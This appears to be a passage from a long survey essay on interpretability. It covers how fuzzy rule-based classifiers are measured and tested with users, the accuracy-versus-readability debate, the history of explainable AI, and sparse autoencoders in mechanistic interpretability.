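A program that minimises only the number of rules can still make a model harder to read, most simply by putting more conditions into each rule. When Ishibuchi and Nojima made the total number of conditions a third goal, the front for the diabetes data contained several two-rule classifiers with between one and six conditions. The classifier with one condition had a training error of 26.9 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for the one with six. A search that counted only rules would have discarded the one-condition classifier.

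Counting conditions closes that gap but leaves others. The 14 fuzzy sets in these experiments come from four partitions of each input, with two, three, four and five sets. Each partition has its own "small", so one rule base can use the word in four senses for the same input without changing either count.

Rule weights can also mislead a reader. In the two-rule classifier from the diabetes example, the rule for class 1 has a weight of 0.68 and the rule for class 2 has a weight of 0.46. The program multiplies each weight by the degree to which the patient fits the rule, then chooses the class with the higher result. A patient who fits the first rule to degree 0.5 and the second to degree 0.7 scores 0.34 and 0.32, so the program chooses class 1 even though the patient fits the second rule better.

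Ishibuchi, Kaisho and Nojima (2009), in *Complexity, interpretability and explanation capability of fuzzy rule-based classifiers*, used very simple artificial problems to show that the least complex system is not always the most interpretable. The temperature sets from the original fan can illustrate the point. Suppose a program must decide whether a room is comfortable, and the strongest rule wins. One possible rule base is:

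- If the temperature is cool, the room is uncomfortable.
- If the temperature is warm, the room is comfortable.
- If the temperature is hot, the room is uncomfortable.

If the program can give rules different weights and leave out conditions, it can also use this one:

- If the temperature is warm, the room is comfortable (weight 1).
- The room is uncomfortable (weight 0.5).

Both versions make the same decision at every temperature, because "warm" wins exactly when its degree is above 0.5. The second has two rules and one condition, while the first has three of each, so the second dominates and the search will discard the first. But the second version's second rule, taken literally, is false for every comfortable room. Readers can make sense of it only if they know the weights or guess that it means "otherwise".

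Ishibuchi and colleagues also found that making a system interpretable is closely related to, but different from, making it able to explain its individual results to users. At 30 degrees, the longer rule base can explain its result with "the temperature is hot." The shorter one has no rule about heat, so the user cannot learn from it whether to open a window or turn on a heater.

*Fuzzy Rule Selection by MOGLS* lists four things that affect how comprehensible a fuzzy system is: the fuzzy sets, the size of the rule base, the simplicity of each rule and the simplicity of the reasoning that combines the rules. Counting rules and conditions measures only the size of the rule base and the simplicity of each rule. It misses the reasoning, which becomes less simple in the comfort example, and the fuzzy sets, which are harder to understand when there are four kinds of "small".

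One remedy would be to find an index such that minimising it also improves others. Cannone, Alonso and Magdalena (2011) tested two candidates in *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*. They ran two sets of experiments, minimising classification error together with the average number of fired rules in one and with the logical view index in the other. The logical view index measures how far a rule base departs from ordinary logic. Minimising the number of fired rules also minimised the logical view index, but the reverse did not hold.

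The difference may arise because a system in which only one rule fires for most inputs behaves almost like a list of ordinary yes-or-no rules, so simplifying it by logic changes little. But when many rules fire together and agree, the system can pass the logical test and still be hard to trace. The number of fired rules therefore looks like the better target of the two indexes. However, it doesn't measure whether the words fit the curves, since it was the same for the original fan and the badly tuned one.

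### Does accuracy have to cost readability?

Most of this research starts from the assumption that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Ishibuchi and Nojima (2009), in *Multiobjective Genetic Fuzzy Systems*, say that a designer cannot maximize accuracy and minimize complexity at the same time. Galende and colleagues trace the conflict to Zadeh's principle of incompatibility, but that principle gives no measure of how much accuracy someone loses by using five rules to classify sonar echoes.

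In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that accurate models must be complicated. She argues that complicated classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from Florida, it predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts use.

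Rudin adds that a fair comparison should include the work of improving the data and the model. An analyst who can read a model may notice a mistake in the data or a badly chosen input, correct it and train a better model. An experiment that fits each method once to a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit.

Part of the argument rests on the idea that many different models can be almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given type of model, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

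error(f) ≤ lowest possible error + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The original fan and the minus-10 fan are a small example, because choosing the readable one costs no accuracy.

This argument makes a simple and accurate model likely in some cases but doesn't guarantee one. Whether one exists depends on the data, and finding it can take a lot of computing. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that such a model is more likely to exist when the outcome is noisy, because then no model can predict it well and complicated models have less of an advantage. The diabetes data fit this pattern, since the classifier gets about a quarter of its predictions wrong whether it has two rules or thirty.

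Recent comparisons on tabular data give mixed evidence on whether accurate models must be harder to interpret. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) tested additive models, which represent each input's effect as a curve and add up the effects. It compared seven versions with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

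*Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presents TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate than carefully tuned combinations of decision trees, which had long been the strongest methods for such data, but nobody can read it as a list of rules. So a complicated model may be more accurate even on small tables, where Rudin's case is strongest. Whether that matters depends on how serious an error would be.

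Fernandez, del Jesus and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call the debate about the trade-off "old-fashioned" and want the field to move on to what users need from explanations. But a designer still has to know how much accuracy is lost by keeping a rule base short, and the fuzzy experiments measured this only on small problems. Ishibuchi and Nojima's largest dataset had 768 examples, and none had more than 60 inputs. They compared their classifiers with decision trees, not with neural networks or large combinations of trees. On these datasets, a few rules were often enough to separate two classes, but separating six classes took more.

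Neither these experiments nor Rudin's claim about structured data covers photographs, recordings or raw text. In such data, each input is something like the brightness of a single pixel. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is bright, the animal is a cat" would be short and easy to read, but a reader would learn little about cats from it.

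## What people said when they were asked

An interpretability index is a guess about how easily people will understand a set of rules, and the obvious way to check it is to show people the rules. Fuzzy systems researchers were slow to do this, and Hüllermeier complained that they took it for granted that rules are easy to understand. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes a way to draw fuzzy rules as a picture. It states in one sentence both that the picture "clearly facilitates" comprehension and that nobody has evaluated it.

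Most existing studies collected opinions. Participants ranked systems or rated explanations, but the researchers did not check whether the participants had understood them.

### A poll without a consensus

Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used indexes. The answers varied so much that at first they seemed to have nothing in common, but a careful comparison revealed some recognisable types of user. The researchers concluded that one numerical index would not be enough, and that an index should adapt to the problem and to what the user cares about.

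People may have disagreed because they differ in which systems they can understand, or because "interpretable" is a vague word. Someone who takes it to mean "short" will judge systems differently from someone who takes it to mean "in familiar terms", even if both would understand every system equally well.

*Combining user's preferences and quality criteria into a new index* (Alonso and Magdalena, 2010) built on the poll. Its index arranges the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy and includes each user's preferences, so it can produce the ranking that a particular user expects. This is useful for a program that designs systems for a known customer, but such an index can hardly ever show that the customer is wrong. Someone who finds the badly tuned fan perfectly clear because it has only three rules could get an index that rates it as perfectly clear.

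### Twelve rules against twelve rules

In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (2019), Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues studied whether people find fuzzy systems with less complex designs more interpretable. At a fuzzy systems conference in Naples in 2017, they gave 25 attendees printed cards and asked them to rank three systems. They asked for rankings because the earlier web poll had suggested that people are more confident ranking systems than scoring them. Each card showed the structure, fuzzy sets and rules of a system that sorts irises into three species from four measurements of the flower.

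The flat design has a single rule base that takes all four measurements. The other two are hierarchies of three small rule bases with two inputs each. In the parallel hierarchy, two rule bases take two measurements each and the third combines their results. In the serial hierarchy, the first rule base takes two measurements, the second takes the first's result and another measurement, and the third takes the second's result and the last measurement. The attendees ranked the designs once with two terms per variable and once with three.

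| Design | Rules | Most interpretable | Second | Least interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, two terms | 16 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Parallel, two terms | 12 | 19 | 4 | 2 |
| Serial, two terms | 12 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Flat, three terms | 81 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Parallel, three terms | 27 | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| Serial, three terms | 27 | 4 | 11 | 10 |

(The first places add up to 26 and 27, so a few people apparently allowed ties.)

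The serial and parallel hierarchies have the same number of rules, and each rule has two conditions, so the total rule length is also the same. By either measure they are equally interpretable, but 19 people ranked the parallel hierarchy first and only 2 ranked the serial one first. With three terms, the counts were 18 and 4. If the number of rules were a sufficient measure of interpretability, the votes should have split about evenly.

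The number of rules may still matter a little. With two terms, the flat design has four more rules than the serial one, and its average rank was slightly better, at 2.28 against 2.48. With three terms, it has 54 more rules, three times as many as the serial design, and its rank was slightly worse, at 2.40 against 2.24. The parallel design has the same number of rules as the serial one but ranked far better both times, at 1.32 and 1.40. So the arrangement of the rules affected people's opinions much more than tripling their number did.

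People may have preferred the parallel design because it has two layers instead of three, so there is less to trace. It can also pair the two sepal measurements and the two petal measurements, which would give both intermediate results an obvious meaning, whereas a serial chain has to mix sepals and petals in an intermediate result. The preference would follow from Magdalena's argument that hierarchies need meaningful intermediate variables, but the study cannot separate this explanation from the effect of having fewer layers.

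The attendees also ranked the systems by how complex they would be to design, and they disagreed sharply. Twelve people called the flat system with 16 rules the least complex, and twelve called it the most complex. Ten ranked the flat system with 81 rules as the least complex. Perhaps some were thinking of the work of writing 81 rules, and others of the difficulty of planning three linked rule bases. For the flat designs, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.4. For the hierarchies, it was between 0.05 and 0.32, which could easily be chance in a group of this size.

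These results come from 25 specialists who looked at one small problem and gave only their opinions. Nobody asked them to work out which species a system would assign to a given flower, so the study shows which design the specialists preferred, but they may not understand that design any better.

### Fitting an index to opinions

*Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2020) used practitioners' views to help shape an interpretability index for hierarchies. Razak and colleagues say that an index is fairly easy to calculate but extremely difficult to validate. Their framework calculates an existing index for each small rule base, combines the values within each layer, and then takes a weighted sum over the layers. The designer chooses the method of combining values and the layer weights.

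Opinions are useful here because people can see the gaps between designs differently from how an index measures them. With the simplest choices, we compute Nauck's index for each rule base, average it within layers and weight all layers equally. For the iris systems with two terms per variable and degrees that add up to 1, the flat design scores 0.05, the serial one 0.29 and the parallel one 0.31. The attendees in Naples, however, saw a wide gap between the parallel and serial designs and hardly any between the serial and flat ones.

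Other choices may fit better, and Razak and colleagues report that their final index captures interpretability as design experts perceive it. But an index based on experts' preferences is no better a guide to understanding than those preferences are.

Pontoizeau and colleagues found in a user study that some criteria from the literature capture features that significantly improve interpretability in practice, while others had less influence than expected. Designers therefore shouldn't give criteria equal weight in an index just because each one sounds sensible.

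### Why a beer is not a stout

Fuzzy systems can also explain individual results in sentences. Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, asked people to rate such sentences. Their classifier assigns beers to eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. The explanations are counterfactual, which means that they describe how a beer would have to differ to count as another style. For each beer in the survey, three methods each produced an explanation. For a Belgian strong ale, these were the conditions for being a stout instead:

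- The short verbal version mentions only a black colour.
- The long verbal version asks for low or low-medium bitterness, a black colour, and standard, high or very high strength.
- The numerical version asks for a darker colour (30.501) and a lower strength (0.078).

Stepin and colleagues also proposed a complexity score:

complexity = 0.5 × (characters / 150) + 0.5 × (average share of each feature's terms that the text mentions).

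The short version has 46 characters and mentions one of the five colour terms, so it scores 0.5 × 46 / 150 + 0.5 × (1/5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.19. The numerical version scores 0.38 and the long one 0.68.

In the first survey, 18 people rated all three explanations for each of five beers on a seven-point scale. Half of them had expertise in fuzzy logic, and all but one had a master's degree or a doctorate.

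| Rating | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|
| Readability | −0.87 |
| Relevance | −0.69 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Accuracy | 0.07 (not significant) |

A second survey asked 60 people only about trust and satisfaction, and each person saw one type of explanation. The correlations with complexity were 0.07 and −0.08, again not significant.

A simple formula predicts quite well whether people will call a sentence readable, at least for these 15 sentences. It is almost no help to a designer in predicting whether people will trust the sentence, and Alonso and colleagues considered trust the most important benefit of readable models.

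In the stout example, people rated the short version 6.3 out of 7 for readability but only 3.9 for accuracy. The long version got 3.8 for readability and 4.8 for accuracy, and the numerical version got 5.8 for both. Across all five beers, people found the numerical explanations about as readable as the short verbal ones (5.67 against 5.70) and somewhat more accurate (5.02 against 4.56). These results fit slightly poorly with the field's founding idea that people think in words and not in numbers, though the differences are small and the participants were used to numbers.

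The survey measured whether the explanations seemed accurate, but their accuracy can be tested directly. Anyone who has the classifier can change the colour to black, run it again and see whether the answer is "stout". Stepin and colleagues also left out all the beers that the classifier had got wrong, because they wanted to avoid misleading explanations. The survey therefore could not show whether explanations help people notice the classifier's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

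*How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (Kaczmarek-Majer, Daňková and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in psychiatry that also relied on opinions. The study used fuzzy rules and verbal summaries to relate acoustic data from patients with bipolar disorder or depression to their mental states. Of the people who responded, 91.7 percent agreed that such interpretations would help psychiatrists in daily care, and 75 percent agreed that they addressed important aspects of the clinical problem. The respondents were more critical of how clear the interpretations were and how well the evidence supported them. The study didn't measure whether any psychiatrist made a better decision with them.

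### Asking people and testing them

The fan whose sets peak at 24, 26 and 28 degrees has the same rules, word for word, as the original fan, so people who see only the rules have no reason to rate the two differently in an opinion survey. If we asked how fast each fan runs at 24 degrees, most people would probably say around 40 percent for both. The original runs at 50 percent and the other at 10, so their answers would expose a fault that no number of ratings would reveal.

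Asking people works better when they know the answer best, as they do when asked what they mean by a word. Razak and colleagues mention that Balázs and Kóczy interviewed users about what they meant by "hot" to build fuzzy sets from the answers. But people can easily be wrong about whether they have understood a model.

A well-known performance test comes from outside fuzzy systems research. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people could see how it calculated the price, while others saw only the result.

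The participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the workings of the two-feature model did this best, but the researchers did not find that these participants followed the model's predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its workings were less able to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

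The short, transparent version of the model was clearly best when people had to predict the model's output, but not when they had to spot its errors. Performance tests therefore don't produce a single measure of interpretability either, and a designer has to test the specific task that users need to do. The experiments used simple price models and members of the public, so the results may not carry over to professionals reading fuzzy rules.

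Stepin and colleagues cite other studies of counterfactual explanations with similarly mixed results. Wang and Yin found that these explanations improved understanding among users who knew the subject well, but did not help them judge how much to trust the model. Olson and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations could help non-experts identify flawed AI agents.

Opinion surveys remain popular partly because they are easy to run. Ranking three cards is quick, while a performance test needs a definite task with right answers and usually more people. Most participants found even the first beer survey long, though it asked only for ratings. Preferences also matter somewhat in practice, because professionals may ignore a tool they dislike.

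### A model for ship inspectors

In *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking*, Pickering, Ciulei and colleagues (2025) describe a fuzzy system they built to help a Dutch inspectorate stop shipping companies from scrapping old ships on beaches in South Asia, where the work is hazardous and pollutes the coast. The system uses 15 features of a ship to predict whether its owner will soon scrap it. Inspectors can then contact the company in time, but they must be able to explain why they chose it.

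The model follows much of the advice in the fuzzy literature. The degrees for each variable add up to 1. A hierarchy reduces more than 14 million possible rules to 507, and people who know the data chose intermediate variables with ordinary names such as "length" and "size".

Pickering and colleagues then assessed the model's interpretability by examining it themselves, though they acknowledge that this is very difficult without a user study. They print the seven rules behind one correct prediction. Under one rule, a ship's length is low if its overall length is large and its length between perpendiculars is medium. An inspector would struggle to explain to a company why a large overall length makes its ship's length low. Another rule gives a low carrying capacity, but the rule in the next layer treats it as medium, probably because the model uses different fuzzy sets for a variable when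 it leaves one layer and when it enters the next.

Pickering and colleagues also shorten the explanation by removing inputs that had little influence on the result. The shortest version has two rules, including the one about length, and covers 85 percent of the decision by their measure of influence.

Inspectors would also need to overrule this model often. Owners scrap 50 of about 500 ships a year. The model flags 280 ships, including 40 of those 50, so the other 240 are false alarms. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, flags 36 ships, 29 of them correctly.

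Pickering and colleagues propose two rounds of tests. The first would examine whether inspectors understand the model's decisions and whether they override the model when they believe it is wrong. To keep inspectors alert, the researchers suggest planting some false predictions, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. The share that inspectors catch would also show how closely they are paying attention.

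The second round would test directly whether the model helps inspectors do their job. The researchers would compare inspectors who use the tool with a control group who work without it, measuring how long each decision takes and how accurately the inspectors identify high-risk ships. But the Netherlands has only 20 ship inspectors, so even if all of them took part, each group would have ten people, and the researchers would probably detect only a large benefit.

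## How the research community grew, shrank and joined explainable AI

Fuzzy systems researchers could have tested their rules on users at any time since the 1970s. The field's history may partly explain why so few did.

### Growth and decline

Alonso and colleagues divide that history into three periods and chart the number of papers on interpretability published each year. Until 1990, experts wrote the rules, and few papers addressed interpretability because researchers assumed that people could read a fuzzy system. From 1990 to 2000, researchers concentrated on learning accurate rules from data. Papers on interpretability remained scarce until the end of the decade, when their number began to climb steeply. After 2000, the field tried to combine expert knowledge with data. The number of papers kept rising until 2009, then fell back to its 2003 level by 2012.

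Two books edited by Casillas, Cordón, Herrera and Magdalena in 2003 set much of the agenda for the third period. *Accuracy improvements in linguistic fuzzy modeling* is about making readable rules more accurate, while *Interpretability issues in fuzzy modeling* is about making accurate models more readable. The second book contains Bodenhofer and Bauer's definition of interpretability, which Alonso and colleagues call the first formal one in the fuzzy literature.

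Gacto and colleagues credit these books with the large number of works that appeared in 2003. Their table of published methods has nine entries dated only 2003, two from 2004, three from 2005 and none from 2006. So 2003 was an unusually busy year, and a fall back to its level is less severe than it sounds.

Alonso and colleagues report the fall without explaining it, so any explanation is a guess. The numbers may have been too small to be steady. The chart's scale ends at 38 papers a year, so one book or special issue could produce a peak. Researchers may also have run out of easy problems, having proposed many constraints and indexes without agreeing on which to adopt. The decline began several years before deep learning came to dominate AI research, so the rise of deep learning probably didn't start it.

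The size of the fall is also unclear. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, 2018) found 1,054 publications on fuzzy systems between 2000 and 2017 by searching a database for words such as "interpretable" and "comprehensible" in titles and keywords. That is an average of 59 a year, more than the earlier chart shows for any year. The earlier chart must have used stricter criteria, so a decline in one count need not appear in the other.

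### What was easy to publish

Gacto and colleagues call measures of accuracy "straightforward and well-known", and researchers probably paired them with simple counts because both were easy to report. Someone with a new learning method could run it on standard datasets, list its error rates beside those of rival methods and add the number of rules with little extra work. A test with people took far more effort, and there was no standard test that would let researchers compare their results.

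These conditions probably steered researchers away from tests with people, but that is an inference. Gacto and colleagues recorded what researchers measured, but did not ask why or find out which papers journals had rejected. Researchers may also have believed that a short list of rules needed no testing.

Some researchers still call their methods interpretable without asking readers. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin (2025) complains that many methods guarantee neither sensible fuzzy sets nor small rule bases, and proposes a faster method for building fuzzy decision trees. The evidence for this method is its accuracy on standard datasets, computing time and rule complexity. Other researchers do now ask readers, as Pontoizeau and colleagues did in a user study the same year.

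Fernandez and colleagues see a similar incentive in machine learning as a whole. They think a "quest for accuracy" probably helped spread black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow. Those models then created a demand for explanations.

### The return as explainable AI

Much of that demand came from outside the research community. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, trace it partly to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which launched a programme on explainable AI in 2015. DARPA wanted to use deep learning in critical applications but needed people to be able to understand and manage it. Berkouk and colleagues, writing for the French data protection authority, analysed more than 16,000 publications and found that the vocabulary of "explainable AI" took off in 2016 and gradually displaced the older word "interpretability".

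The new field was open to outsiders. Of its 100 most-cited authors, nearly 60 percent had published nothing on deep learning before joining the field. Only 10 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI appear in the collection. Berkouk and colleagues don't say how many of the newcomers came from fuzzy logic, but fuzzy researchers clearly had grounds to join.

In *XAI*, Bouchon-Meunier, Laurent and Lesot call explainable AI a natural application domain for fuzzy set theory. Fernandez and colleagues present evolutionary fuzzy systems, which are programs that evolve rule bases, as a way to build explainable AI. They treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as buzzwords with equivalent meanings, the first traditional and the second newer. Their article credits fuzzy systems with "inherent interpretability", but its warning that a fuzzy system "is not interpretable per se" is better supported.

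By 2021 researchers were using the new label in *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*, where Mendel and Bonissone published *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*. Words that didn't fit their curves were still a problem. In *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024) warn that a fuzzy system may explain its results badly if its terms aren't grounded in meaning.

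### Two literatures on one question

In the 2018 bibliometric analysis, 1,054 of the 3,737 publications on explainable AI, or 28 percent, came from the fuzzy community. Three of the five most-cited papers were about fuzzy systems.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the search matched words rather than subjects. Fuzzy researchers had used "interpretability" as a keyword for years, while a paper on the same problem in neural networks might have used "visualization" or "rule extraction" instead and been missed. The search also picked up unrelated work, such as a scale for rating the quality of aerial images. It dates from October 2017, when the new field was just starting to grow.

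The same study also mapped citations, placing two authors close together if the same papers tended to cite both. Fuzzy researchers formed two compact clusters, separate from everyone else. The United States led the field as a whole in publications and citations but was not among the top five countries for fuzzy work. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar thought fuzzy researchers and the rest of the field were "unnecessarily separated".

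Because of this separation, people make the same discovery twice. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who argued in 2016 that rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Some fuzzy researchers had said this about their own rules in the 1990s. Yet the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) still describes rule-based learners as "clearly transparent models", though it adds that rules with many conditions can be hard to interpret.

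Researchers have offered at least two explanations for why outsiders paid so little attention. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* blames a "historical and ongoing reluctance" to use fuzzy methods, partly because other researchers don't know the theory and prefer sharp categories or probabilities. A 2025 review by Pickering, Cohen and De Baets blames the fuzzy researchers themselves. It concludes, according to Tekin's *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers* (2026), that fuzzy methods are missing from the mainstream discussion mainly because nobody compared them with current explanation methods. The second explanation is easier to act on, and Tekin's study tries to do so.

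### Fuzzy rules that imitate a black box

Tekin leaves the black box as it is and uses fuzzy rules to imitate it. The method works as follows:

1. The program runs the black box on the training examples and records its answers.
2. For each input, it finds the values at which those answers tend to change. It then centres three fuzzy sets, called low, medium and high, between these values.
3. It picks the four to seven most informative inputs and considers every combination of their terms. Each combination becomes a rule, whose conclusion is the answer that the black box most often gives to the examples that fit it.
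4. It discards weak rules and removes conditions that make little difference.
5. For a new case, the remaining rules vote, and those that fit the case best and were most reliable in training count for most.

Tekin tested this on 12 classification datasets with four kinds of black box, including neural networks and random forests. On cases held back from training, the fuzzy rules gave the same answer as the black box 88.9 percent of the time. An ordinary decision tree trained for the same task agreed 90.0 percent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study's headline figure of 0.893 comes from a smaller experiment that used five datasets and only random forests. A basic version of a 1992 fuzzy method scored 0.736 in that experiment.

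At 88.9 percent agreement, if a bank used the black box to decide 1,000 loan applications, the rules would give a different decision for about 111 of them. For those applications, reasons drawn from the rules would explain a decision the bank had not made. The bank could find these cases by running both models and comparing the answers, but it would still have no explanation for those applicants.

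Agreement can also be high when the rules explain little. If a black box approves 90 percent of applications, the single rule "approve everyone" matches 90 percent of its decisions but explains none of its refusals. Even perfect agreement would not show that the rules describe how the black box works, because different rules can produce identical outputs, as with the original fan and the minus-10 fan.

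Tekin argues that the fuzzy rules are easier to read than the tree, which depends on what one counts.

| | Fuzzy rules | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the black box | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Average number of rules or branches | 175.8 | 17.3 |
| Estimated items to keep in mind per rule | 3.6 | 8.6 |

In the last row, each word counts as one item and each numerical threshold as two. If a threshold counted as one, the tree's figure would be 4.3, so most of the gap comes from this assumption. Sabbatini's model of reading effort uses the opposite assumption. Tekin did not test on people whether thresholds should count double. Tekin says the evidence for readability is indirect and a user study should follow.

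The list of fuzzy rules can be much shorter. A selection with a median of four rules per dataset still agreed with the black box 87.3 percent of the time. The wording of the rules is a more serious problem. Tekin considers "High chest pain type and High thalassemia predict heart disease" immediately understandable to an expert. But a type of chest pain is a category, so "high" can only refer to the dataset's code number for it. For real quantities such as age, the fuzzy sets follow the black box's behaviour, so "low" may cover ages that no reader would call low.

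The rules can still help an auditor find important problems. On data about repeat offending, some of them had race as a condition, which suggests that the black box may depend on race. The auditor could check by changing that input and running the black box again. Tekin also proposes using disagreement among the rules as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. Disagreement scored 0.586 at detecting the black box's mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas the black box's own probabilities scored 0.766.

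Other current projects add a layer of explanation to fuzzy models, on the assumption that users need more than the rules. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* applies methods designed for black-box models to a fuzzy system. *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* (2025) has a language model turn fuzzy results about heart disease into prose. It reports shorter texts and significant differences in how often the language model made things up, which its abstract presents as a hint of faithfulness.

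### The same complaint about mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who study language models have had a similar quarrel over old and new work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities. The older one belongs to natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. By 2016 it was analysing what neural networks had learned about grammar, and it held its own workshop from 2018. The newer one grew out of work on image networks by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the group turned to language models in 2021.

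Until mid-2023 the newer community shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many researchers in the older community did not know it existed. When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing known methods. One example is activation patching, which tests what a part of a network does by replacing its activity with activity from a different run. A popular guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

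Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, so this is partly one side's account, but anyone can check the dates. Missing the earlier work can also lead researchers to misread their results. The older community had used probes, small classifiers trained to find a particular kind of information in a network's activity, and discovered that badly designed ones could seem to find more information in random numbers than in what the network had learned. Someone who doesn't know this may take a probe's success as evidence about the network.

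The newcomers' defenders reply that their questions are different. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report the defenders' argument that studying mechanisms in detail gives deeper insight into how a model behaves. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this. The approach was new in research on images, where the usual method was to highlight important pixels. In language models, the newcomers explained how pairs of components work together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described single components. The models had also changed greatly since the first studies of grammar. These are good reasons to do new research, but the old precautions still apply, because a probe can mislead its user whatever the model's size.

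Publication counts are a poor guide to this field too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications for 2024 in the Web of Science database under "mechanistic interpretability", compared with 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence". They note that the search misses blog posts and papers that use the methods without using the term.

In both cases the older community adopted the newer name. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect this to incentives: students need advisers, researchers need grants, and charities had given millions of dollars for research on mechanistic interpretability. Fuzzy researchers may have had similar reasons for using the term "explainable AI", but the only evidence for this is the timing.

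## Naming the parts of a trained neural network

The designer of a fuzzy system begins with words and draws a curve for each one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with a trained network, whose parts nobody named in advance, and look for parts that words might fit.

The obvious parts to name are the neurons, the small units that do the network's calculations. As a language model reads a text, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every word. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that its researchers could name some neurons at once, but that the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. The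 patterns seldom interfere with each other because only a few concepts come up at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To undo the superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. The technique came from signal processing, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early example of its use on language models. The autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths z, and then uses z to rebuild the activations as x̂:

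z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which switches many features off. Each column of D holds the pattern of neurons that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible over many texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the total squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active.

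Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. "Bridges" has the pattern (1, 0), "courts" has (0, 1) and "poems" has (0.6, 0.8). On some text the activations are (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges 3, courts 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Poems 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poems 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

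The penalty favours one feature over two. It also makes the chosen feature slightly too weak, because the last bit of strength would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. But a text about a lawsuit over a bridge would produce the same two numbers, and the best description by this measure would still be "poems". Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so such coincidences should be rarer, but the method still assumes that the sparsest description is the right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related limit. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

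Designers also usually fix the length of each pattern at 1. Otherwise, the program could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every pattern, which would leave the rebuilt activations unchanged and make no feature less active. A newer type of autoencoder, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) does for a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

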